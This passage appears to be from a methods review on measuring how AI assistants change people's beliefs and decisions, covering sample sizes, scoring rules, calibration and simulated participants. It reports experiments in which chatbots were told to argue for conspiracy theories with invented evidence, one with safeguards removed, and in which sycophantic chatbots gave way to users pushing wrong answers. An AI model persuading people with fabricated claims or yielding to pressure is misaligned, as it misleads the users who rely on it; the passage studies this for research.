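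The false claims did not necessarily cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive (−0.73 points, p = 0.157). Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points without significantly changing persuasion, so greater accuracy need not make a model less persuasive.

Combining the most persuasive settings raised the average effect from 9.4 to 15.9 points, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%. Picking the best of many combinations usually exaggerates their effect, because some rank highly by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by using predictions from a model fitted without the conversations in question to choose the combinations.

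People who returned for a follow-up a month after talking to GPT-4o retained 36% of the initial effect from the ten-issue conversation and 42% from the one with the longer list. The advantage of conversation over a written message appears to conflict with the election-rumour study by Linegar and colleagues, but that study could have missed a modest difference. A nine-minute conversation can also contain far more information than a 200-word message, so a fairer test would give readers a text as long and detailed as the average conversation.

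### Changing a belief or changing what people do with it

A factorial design can also show whether an AI changes what people believe or how they act on a belief. *Central Bank Communication, Conversational AI, and Macroeconomic Expectations*, a trial registered for June to December 2026, has a suitable design. A chatbot tells about 3,000 people in the US about Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the Federal Reserve. It describes him either as hawkish, meaning that he favours high interest rates to control inflation, or as dovish. The second factor is whether the conversation is a single exchange or a structured discussion in two phases. The trial measures people's economic expectations and how well they reason about the effects of interest rates.

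Suppose a similar trial also measured planned spending and found these differences between people who got the hawkish message and people who got the dovish one.

| Outcome | Single exchange | Structured discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected inflation | −1 point | −1 point |
| Planned spending on large purchases | +1% | +4% |

The message changes expected inflation by the same amount in both columns, but people who discussed it respond four times as strongly, so the discussion changed how strongly they act on the belief. If expected inflation had instead fallen by 4 points after the discussion, the response per point would have been the same in both columns, and the discussion would have worked by changing the belief.

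This reasoning assumes that the message affects spending only through expected inflation, but it may also affect spending by changing other beliefs. *How Does Consumption Respond to News about Inflation?* reports an experiment in which randomly chosen Dutch households received information about inflation. Lower expected inflation led them to spend more on durable goods, probably because they also became more optimistic about their real income. A trial should therefore measure other beliefs that the message might change.

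*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on real property tax appeals. Access to a chatbot raised the share of households that appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. Since 78% of households with access started a conversation, the effect on those households was about 9.1 / 0.78 = 11.7 percentage points, assuming that access made no difference to the rest. Based on logs and transcripts, the chatbot appeared to help people evaluate and act on the information available to them. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because it depends on how households chose to use the chatbot.

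*Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior*, which appears to be the registration for the same trial, describes a website with supporting evidence and a step-by-step guide. Some households got a version that also had a chatbot, either the more human-like Marina or the less human-like TaxBot. Human-likeness is nested within the chatbot factor, meaning that it varies only among households that had a chatbot, so the trial can estimate its effect only for those households.

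### How many people the label experiment needs

The power of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. When each person gives one answer, which they either accept or reject, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the acceptance rates in the two groups. For a two-sided test at the 5% level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. If the label lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 40%, then n = 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

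The observed fall has to be about 7 points to count as significant with 385 people per group, and 19 points with 50 per group. A study with 50 per group would detect the true 10-point fall about one time in six, and the estimated fall would then be nearly twice the true size or more. A collection of small studies with significant results can therefore badly overstate the effect.

The formula also applies to the second half of the label hypothesis, that acceptance of correct answers falls by no more than 3 points. The denominator becomes the squared difference between the true fall and the 3-point limit, and z₁ drops to 1.645 because the test is one-sided.

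| Aim | People per group |
| --- | --- |
| Detect a fall from 50% to 40% in acceptance of wrong answers | 385 |
| Detect a fall from 50% to 45% | 1,560 |
| Show that the fall is more than 10 points, if it is really 15 | 1,500 |
| Rule out a loss of more than 3 points from 80% acceptance of correct answers, if there is really no loss | 2,200 |
| The same, if the label really costs 1 point | 5,000 |

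Showing that the label does little harm therefore takes almost six times as many people as detecting its benefit. A researcher who planned only for the benefit would recruit 770 people and probably learn nothing definite about the harm. With 2,200 people per group, the study would almost always detect a 10-point benefit, so the chance of passing both tests would be close to 80%.

Interactions need even larger samples. An interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half of the people, so its standard error is twice that of a main effect. Detecting a 10-point interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a 10-point main effect, about 3,080 instead of 770. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes sixteen times the 770, or about 12,300. With the 770 people in the example of short and long answers, the interval for the 8-point interaction would run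 from about −6 to 22.

The central-bank trial has the same limit. With 3,000 people in four equal groups, it has 80% power to detect a main effect of 0.10 standard deviations, but an interaction would have to be at least 0.20 to be detected with the same power. If the trial finds no significant interaction, the conversation could still matter moderately.

### Several answers per person and several outcomes

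Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but ten answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of ten people. Some people accept almost everything an AI tells them, and others accept very little. The number of answers needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person.

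Suppose everyone sees twenty answers, four of them wrong, and ρ is 0.2. For wrong answers the factor is 1.6, so the study needs 385 × 1.6 = 616 responses per group, or 154 people. For correct answers the factor is 4, so it needs 2,200 × 4 = 8,800 responses per group, or 550 people. Each additional question per person would reduce the number of people needed by a smaller amount. Even with unlimited correct answers per person, the study would need 0.2 × 2,200 = 440 people per group.

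Ignoring the correlation can produce false findings. If each person judged ten answers and the researcher analysed the judgements as if they all came from different people, a label with no effect would appear significant about 24% of the time instead of 5%. The usual remedy is a mixed model, a type of regression that estimates how much responses vary between people and between questions. Including questions matters because a label may happen to work well on the few the researcher chose.

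A measurement taken before the experiment can also reduce the number of participants needed. If it has a correlation of r with the outcome, adjusting for it reduces the variance of the estimated effect by a fraction of about r², so a correlation of 0.7 would cut the required sample roughly in half. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the opinions people held before the conversation.

Measuring many outcomes raises the chance of a false finding. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but limits the chance of any false finding to the same level. With five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It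 ranks the same five p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/5, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| 0.012 | No | Significant | Significant |
| 0.030 | No | No | Significant |
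| 0.040 | No | No | Significant |
| 0.200 | No | No | No |

Holm's method suits a few preregistered hypotheses, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for promising leads. A Bonferroni correction for five outcomes would raise the required sample from 385 people per group to about 570, and the 0.005 threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend for new causal claims would raise it to about 650. The label hypothesis needs no correction for its two halves because it counts as supported only if both pass, so testing both doesn't increase the chance of a false positive.

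### What simulated participants can add

Samples of this size are expensive, and some researchers have proposed using language models in place of people. They give a model a description of a person, show it the experiment and record its answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to check such simulations against data from people. In the largest comparison, of 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

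These two figures limit what a researcher can learn from a simulation about a new idea. If 10 of 100 possible design features really affected users, a simulation with those rates would flag about 8 of the 10 that do and about 75 of the 90 that don't. A flagged feature would then have a 10% chance of having a real effect, which is no better than picking at random. Both figures are maximums and may come from different models, and some of the original null results may have missed real effects, so a good simulation might do better. Two large comparisons also found correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.85 between simulated and human effect sizes, although the simulated effects were too large.

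Ranking candidates by effect size is therefore probably more useful than testing which effects are significant. A researcher with fifty possible wordings for the "not sure" label could simulate all of them and test the top five on people. Researchers can also use simulation to find confusing instructions before they pay for participants. Hullman and colleagues distinguish this exploratory use, where human data come afterwards, from treating the simulated results as evidence about people.

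Another approach combines simulated and human answers. Suppose a model predicts how 10,000 people would respond to the labelled version, and its predictions average 30% acceptance of a wrong answer. The researcher then runs the experiment on 200 of those people and finds that 42% accept it, compared with the 31% predicted for them. Adding this 11-point error to the overall prediction gives an estimate of 41%. The correction is fair if the 200 are a random sample of the 10,000. If they were all students, for example, the model's error might be different for everyone else. The combined estimate is more precise than one based on the 200 human answers alone only if the predictions track differences between people well enough.

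Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, recommend a simpler method for experiments with only real participants. A model predicts each person's outcome without seeing the result, and the researcher adjusts for the prediction as for any other earlier measurement. Random assignment keeps the estimate essentially unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In two experiments with 600 people each, on organ donation and green energy, GPT-5.4 made its predictions from each person's answers to about 500 earlier survey questions, which reduced the variance by only 2% and 14%. A 14% reduction would lower the sample needed from 385 people per group to about 330.

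Arbour and colleagues also tried using the predictions to estimate how each person would have responded to the version they did not see. The experiments tested whether people choose an option more often when it is the default.

| Estimated effect of the default | Organ donation | Green energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People only | +4 points | +25 points |
| People plus unadjusted predictions | −28 points | −20 points |

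The predictions reversed the sign of both effects and reduced the standard errors, so the wrong estimates looked more precise than the right ones. This is the main danger in relying on simulated participants. A researcher can easily generate a million of them, but the confidence interval will narrow around the effect on the model, which may be far from the effect on people.

AI design features are particularly hard to test with simulated participants. The label can work only if people notice it, remember it and bother to check the answer, whereas a language model processes every word on the screen. This may be one reason why simulated participants outperformed real ones in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. A model's training data may also include reports of a published experiment, so matching that experiment's result does not show that the model can predict the result of a new one.

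## Measuring the accuracy of beliefs and decisions

To judge whether an AI made people's decisions better or worse, a researcher first needs a definition of a good decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) takes its definition from economics and statistics. A decision problem has four parts: an uncertain fact about the world (the state), some information related to it (the signal), the actions a person can choose from, and a scoring rule that gives each action a score in each state.

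For the invented assistant, the state is whether its answer is correct. The signal is the answer, with or without the "not sure" label. The user can accept the answer or skip the question. Suppose accepting a correct answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 1 point, and skipping scores 0. Out of 100 answers, 20 are wrong. The label appears on 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the correct ones.

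| | Correct | Wrong | Average score for accepting | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled answers | 8 | 12 | −0.2 | Skip |
| Unlabelled answers | 72 | 8 | +0.8 | Accept |

The best action depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only half a point, accepting a labelled answer would earn 0.1 points on average, so accepting it would be better than skipping it.

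A good decision can still turn out badly. If Dev accepts an unlabelled answer that happens to be wrong, Dev loses a point but has decided well, because nine out of ten unlabelled answers are correct. Chloe, who accepts a labelled answer that happens to be correct, has decided badly. Similarly, Hullman and colleagues point out that taking an umbrella because of the forecast is not a mistake, even if the day stays dry. With this assistant, even perfect decisions would earn only 64 points, compared with 80 for someone who already knew the answers.

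Researchers can therefore fault a decision only if participants had enough information to work out a better one. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that each mistake costs them $0.50, and they see a figure described as the model's confidence in its prediction. But they don't know how often flights run late, or exactly what probability the confidence figure represents. If people who also see an explanation follow more of the wrong predictions, the researchers may call this over-reliance, although participants could not tell when following the AI was the better choice. They could tell if they were told that the figure is the chance that this particular prediction is right.

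This gap is common. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 39 had a correct answer to score against, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying too much on the AI. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants all the information they needed to identify the best action, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions. The other 29 left out at least one necessary part. Only 7 of the 39 paid participants by the same scoring rule used to judge them, and 14 paid a flat fee. Practice may have improved since 2021.

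The other 29 studies can still show whether an AI raised accuracy, but the researchers cannot conclude from them that people without the AI used their information badly.

### What the standard leaves out

The standard applies only when researchers can eventually establish the true state and score everyone's actions in the same way. Hullman and colleagues set aside 7 of the 46 experiments because they dealt with matters such as perceived fairness or taste in music. Many questions people ask chatbots are equally open-ended, including how to vote or whether to forgive a friend. People also act for reasons that experimenters haven't scored, such as wanting to feel like a good citizen when they vote.

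People also bring their own knowledge to an experiment. Dev arrived thinking that Sydney is probably the capital of Australia, so there is no agreed starting point for judging Dev's reasoning. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording each person's own answer first and treating the task as a choice between that answer and the AI's.

Giving participants full information also makes an experiment less realistic, since ordinary users rarely know how often their assistant is wrong. A company that wants to know whether the label helps users answer more questions correctly should probably not tell participants the error rate. Its experiment would then measure the label's effect on accuracy, but not whether users had reasoned well.

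### Scoring a stated probability

A person's choice is weak evidence of how strong the belief behind it is. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes someone deciding whether to salt a car park on a cold night. They lose 10 points if they salt and it doesn't freeze, and 100 points if they don't salt and it does. Salting is the better choice when 100p > 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of freezing, which means when p is above about 9%. An AI that raised someone's estimate from 15% to 95% would greatly change their belief without changing their decision.

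Researchers therefore often ask for a probability, and they need a rule for scoring it. Paying people an amount equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened rewards exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. An honest report earns 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 on average, while claiming to be certain of sun earns 0.70.

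A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. (Some papers, such as *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), subtract the squared gap from 1 so that higher scores are better.) For someone whose true belief is q, the expected score is

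q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the person reports, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so the person gets the best expected score by reporting honestly.

Suppose an AI raises a user's belief from 70% to 90% in two claims, one true and one false.

| | Belief before | Belief after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
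| True claim | 70% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| False claim | 70% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 70% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Belief in the true claim became more accurate, but the mean score got worse because squaring gives large errors more weight. A researcher who had tested only the true claim would have reported that the AI helped.

The mix of true and false claims in a test can change whether an AI appears to improve or reduce accuracy. If nine claims in ten were true, the same AI would improve the mean score from 0.13 to 0.09. Researchers should therefore test a share of false claims similar to what users encounter in practice, or report results for true and false claims separately.

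The logarithmic score is also proper. It equals −ln(p), where p is now the probability the person gave to the correct answer. For the false claim, it would worsen from 1.20 to 2.30. Someone who was 100% sure of a false claim would get an infinite score, so a single careless answer could make a study's average infinite. The Brier score avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

### Telling true claims from false ones

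Discernment is a person's average belief in true claims minus their average belief in false ones. In the example it is zero both before and after the AI's help, because the user believed the two claims equally each time. The AI made the user more credulous without changing their ability to tell true from false. A user who instead moved from 70% to 50% on both claims would improve their mean Brier score from 0.29 to 0.25, again with no change in discernment. (Researchers can split the Brier score into parts that separate these two kinds of change.)

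In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline. Fact checks written by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points, mainly by raising belief in true headlines. Fact checks from ChatGPT 3.5 changed it by −4.5 points, with an interval from −10.0 to 0.9, even though ChatGPT had correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines.

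An exploratory breakdown helps to explain this. Belief fell by 13 points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and rose by 9 points for the two false headlines it was unsure about. ChatGPT called 22 of the 40 headlines false, so participants may have found "unsure" reassuring by comparison. The evidence for this rise is weak because it comes from two headlines and an old model, but trials of a "not sure" label should check whether the label increases belief in false headlines.

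Two reasonable measures of discernment can give different results for the same people. Suppose one person rates every true claim 5 out of 7 and every false claim 4, and another rates every true claim 7 and every false claim 1. The difference in average ratings is 1 point for the first person and 6 for the second. A ranking measure, the chance that someone rates a random true claim above a random false one, is 100% for both.

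*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found this disagreement in an experiment with 749 Americans. Some participants received a briefing on persuasion tactics common in misinformation, with a reminder that such tactics don't prove a claim false. Compared with no briefing, this increased the difference in ratings by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale (p = .39) and raised the ranking measure from 76% to 80% (p = .047). Guo and colleagues had preregistered the difference in ratings as their main outcome, so the ranking result is best treated as a hypothesis for another study to test.

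Belief in true claims, reported separately, was almost identical in every group. A discernment score alone could not have shown this. If a briefing greatly lowered belief in true claims and lowered belief in false ones slightly further, discernment would rise even though the briefing had mostly spread doubt.

### Eliciting probabilities and paying for honesty

To elicit a probability, researchers usually ask participants to move a slider between 0 ("definitely false") and 100 ("definitely true"). *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) distinguishes between using a scoring rule to encourage honest reports and using one to measure how good the reports are. A researcher who pays a flat fee can still calculate Brier scores, but participants earn nothing extra for thinking hard or admitting what they really believe. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) reports that incentives improved people's discernment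 of news posts with images taken out of context, although it scored each person on only four to six posts.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that paying participants according to their Brier scores assumes that they are indifferent to risk. Suppose participants receive $1 minus their Brier score, and Ana believes a claim is 70% likely to be true. Reporting 70% pays her 91 cents if the claim is true and 51 cents if it is false, or 79 cents on average by her own estimate. Reporting 50% pays 75 cents either way. If Ana dislikes risk, she may report 50%, and the researcher will underestimate the strength of her belief.

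A binarized scoring rule avoids the problem by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. An honest report gives Ana a 79% chance of winning $1, while reporting 50% gives her a 75% chance. Anyone who would rather win than lose should therefore report honestly, however cautious they are. *M Equilibrium* (2018) used this method to pay people for their beliefs about what opponents in a game would do.

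The method still assumes that people value the prize equally whether or not the claim is true. That assumption would fail if researchers asked people how likely they were to lose their jobs, because a dollar is worth more to someone who is out of work. Participants would then do better to overstate the risk. The incentive is also small, since honesty raises Ana's chance of winning by only 4 percentage points. Many participants will not follow the formula either, so it probably helps to tell them plainly that honest answers give the best chance of winning.

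### A weaker belief or a reversed one

If Dev's belief that Sydney is Australia's capital drops from 70% to 55%, it has weakened. If it drops to 40%, it has reversed, because Dev now thinks the claim is more likely false than true. The average change in a group's beliefs doesn't show whether any of them reversed. Suppose everyone in two groups starts out 70% sure of a false claim. In the first group, everyone drops to 60%. In the second, a quarter of people drop to 30% and the rest stay at 70%. Belief falls by 10 points on average in both groups, but only people in the second group stopped believing the claim.

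Which result is better depends on what people do with the belief. The mean Brier score is slightly better in the first group, at 0.36 compared with 0.39. But if people act on a claim whenever they think it more likely true than false, only the second group will behave differently. Counting only reversals would also mislead, because it would include a move from 51% to 49% but miss one from 95% to 55%. Researchers should report the average change, the share of reversals and the spread of individual changes.

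### An AI that argues for or against a conspiracy theory

A persuasion experiment has to push beliefs in both directions to show whether an AI is better at spreading truth than falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against the theory, and participants then rated their belief again.

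Starting with unsure people leaves room for belief to move either way. It also avoids comparing believers who hear counterarguments with sceptics who hear supporting ones, two groups that differ in many other ways. But the results may not apply to people with firm views. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a rise in belief nearly always meant a loss of accuracy.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

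| Experiment and model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except in the third experiment, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. In the first experiment, the effects in the two directions differed by only 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 4.0. But equal shifts in belief can affect accuracy differently. Someone who began at the average rating of 55 and moved by the average amount would end at about 69 or 43. If the theory was false, their Brier score would worsen from 0.30 to 0.47 at the higher rating and improve to 0.18 at the lower one.

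In the first experiment, belief shifted by at least 40 points for 16% of people when the AI argued against the theory, but for only 7% when it argued for it. The averages don't show this difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. The scale may explain part of the difference, because people who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points and those who started below 40 couldn't fall by that much. With an average starting belief of 55, more people probably started above 60 than below 40.

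None of the experiments had a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so part of each change in ratings might have happened without the AI. To rule this out, Costello and colleagues rely on two earlier studies in which such control groups hardly changed their ratings.

*Science* has attached an expression of concern to one of those studies, which it published in 2024. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes that the researchers found errors in the study's public dataset and inconsistent screening of participants, but report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

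The other study, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), provides stronger evidence on how to measure such beliefs. It included a control group that talked with an AI about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs. It also tested the wording of the statement that participants rated. In these experiments, an AI writes the statement from the participant's account, so the statement may include the participant's evidence for the theory. Someone who learns that one piece of evidence is wrong might then give a lower rating while still believing the theory. Talking with the AI still reduced belief when the statement left out the evidence.

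### Accuracy instructions, corrections and sharing

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, 5.9% of its claims were false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment, and belief rose about three fifths less. Arguing against the theories was about as effective as before.

The researchers recruited a separate sample for each experiment, so they did not randomly assign the accuracy instruction. The samples differed, with an average age of 59 in the second experiment and 48 in the third. But if the third group had been harder to persuade, arguments against the theories should also have worked much less well, and they did not. The instruction is therefore the more likely explanation, though a trial that randomised it would show whether this is right.

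The AI instructed to be accurate did not support the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it did support the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, because it could mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out context.

Models also differed without such an instruction. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points among the people assigned to hear arguments for it.

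After the AI had argued for a theory, participants learned that it might have misled them and had a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The new beliefs were therefore reversible, but the correction came immediately and drew on a full transcript of the first conversation. People misled by an AI in everyday life would seldom receive such a correction.

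In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When the AI argued for the theory, willingness to post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and 4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

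These three models had raised belief by 16 to 23 points, so a researcher who measured only belief would have overestimated how far the theories might spread. People may hesitate to post something they find plausible if it could embarrass them. No one actually posted anything, so the experiment measures intentions rather than behaviour.

### Questions with no agreed answer

There is no ground truth for whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss this and two similar proposals with one of four versions of a chatbot. Compared with the ordinary version, the version told to put accuracy above agreement moved people towards disagreeing with the proposals. This shows that the instruction affected opinions, but not whether it improved them. Researchers can still measure four related things.

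The simplest measure of accuracy is whether people know the relevant facts. An experiment on a plastics ban could test whether people know how much plastic waste comes from packaging, or what happened to litter where governments introduced a ban. The choice of facts can favour one side, so the researcher should have supporters and opponents of the ban each propose half the questions.

Forecasts are useful because researchers can eventually check them against what happens. Participants might estimate the probability that a particular country will pass a ban within a year, and the researcher can later calculate their Brier scores, where lower is better. One question is not enough, because everyone in the experiment is predicting the same event. Suppose the true chance is 60%, and one AI leads its users to say 60% while another leads them to say 90%. If the country passes the ban, the users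 who said 60% score 0.16 and those who said 90% score 0.01. The worse AI will therefore look better 60% of the time, however many people take part. Over many such questions, the better AI's users would average 0.24 and the worse AI's users 0.33.

Researchers can measure whether people's beliefs are consistent without knowing the right answer. If someone gives a 70% chance that a ban would reduce litter and a 50% chance that it would not, at least one estimate must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Researchers can also change which political party is said to back a proposal and see whether people apply the same standard. A sycophantic AI might make people less consistent by agreeing with whichever version of a question they ask. But people can be consistent and still be wrong.

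Finally, participants can try to state the opposing case. Supporters of the ban write the best argument against it, and opponents, who don't know which AI the writer used, judge whether it sounds like an opponent wrote it. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this an ideological Turing test. It measures how well people understand a view they reject. However, good writers have an advantage, and participants may repeat what the AI told them.

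### Why users' ratings cannot stand in for accuracy

When accuracy is hard to measure, users' ratings of an AI may be a misleading substitute. Naveed and Fain tested the four versions of their chatbot on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a wrong answer. The version that prioritised accuracy ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. But people who discussed policy with the most accurate version rated it 0.5 to 0.8 points below the ordinary one for respect, satisfaction and trust, on five-point scales. The ordinary and sycophantic versions received similar ratings.

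These results show that two chatbots can differ greatly in how well they stand up to pressure without their ratings reflecting it. They don't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the ratings came from conversations about opinions, where users had little chance to notice factual errors, and all four versions did about equally well on questions without pressure. The accurate version may also have disagreed in an unpleasant way.

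*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly compares satisfaction with perceived accuracy by having the same 599 people rate both. Each participant saw 18 responses, including correct answers, invented answers and, in most groups, refusals to answer. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then invented answers, then refusals, even though they rated the invented answers less accurate than the correct ones. A company that chose features by satisfaction alone would therefore prefer an assistant that invents answers to one that declines to answer. It might reject the "not sure" label for the same reason.

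In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was badly wrong (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

The conspiracy experiments measured ratings and beliefs in the same conversations, and the ratings were not a reliable way to identify the AI that was misleading people. In the first two experiments, Costello and colleagues found that participants gave higher ratings to the AI that argued for the theories. In the first, participants scored the strength of that AI's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theories, and saw both as about equally unbiased. But in an analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, participants gave higher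 overall ratings to the AI that argued against the theories.

The timing of a rating also affects what it measures. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, confidence indicators stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right. People who rate an assistant before learning this can judge only how convincing it seemed. A trial of the "not sure" label could collect ratings before and after participants see the correct answers, and compare each set with how many questions the participants got right.

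## Measuring calibration and the willingness to withhold judgment

An AI can make people overconfident on average. It can also change how well their confidence matches their accuracy, or how well they tell their right answers from their wrong ones. These effects need separate measures. Suppose Ben answers 100 questions with an AI's help and says how likely each answer is to be correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share correct |
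| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50 | 70% |
| 60% | 50 | 50% |

Ben's average confidence is 75%, but only 60% of the answers are correct, so Ben is overconfident by 15 percentage points on average. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, and Ben is overconfident by 20 points at one level and 10 at the other. A calibration curve plots accuracy against confidence, and Ben's lies below the diagonal, where the two are equal. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. Ben's more confident answers are correct more often, so the confidence ratings are somewhat useful for deciding which answers to check.

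Someone can be badly calibrated without being overconfident on average. Suppose Chloe is 90% sure of half the answers and 50% sure of the rest, and 70% are correct in each half. Chloe's average confidence is 70%, which equals the accuracy, but the confidence ratings are useless for identifying mistakes.

Some studies measure calibration only on average across questions. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used a language model to solve law-school reasoning problems. Participants scored about 3 points above a normative baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. An estimate of a total score doesn't show which answers a person was wrongly sure of.

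The Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, reflects both calibration and resolution. It equals

Σwₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σwₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

where wₖ is the share of answers at confidence level k, pₖ is the stated confidence, qₖ is the share of those answers that are correct, and ȳ is the share correct overall. Statisticians call the three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures error, so lower is better.

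| Part | Calculation for Ben | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5)² | 0.025 |
| Resolution | 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6)² | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.240 |

Ben's Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255. If a new display led Ben to say 70% and 50% instead of 90% and 60%, the reliability term would fall to zero and the score would improve to 0.230.

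Suppose that a different display helps Ben sort the answers better, so that 90% of the answers he is surer of are correct and 30% of the others are. His average overconfidence is still 15 points, and reliability worsens to 0.045. But resolution rises to 0.090, and the Brier score improves to 0.195. A researcher who measured only calibration would report that the display did harm, although Ben now knows much better which answers to check.

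When an AI changes how many answers are correct, the uncertainty term changes too. If accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, this term would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, and the Brier score could improve a lot without people knowing any better which of their answers were wrong. Researchers should therefore report the parts of the score separately.

A group can have a better calibration curve and also be more confident. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were more confident than a control group throughout, and better calibrated at moderate to high confidence. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with model access scored about 45% and the control group about 35%, so both groups were badly overconfident. The curve alone doesn't show which group was more overconfident on average, because that also depends on how often each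 group gave high confidence ratings.

### How many answers each person needs

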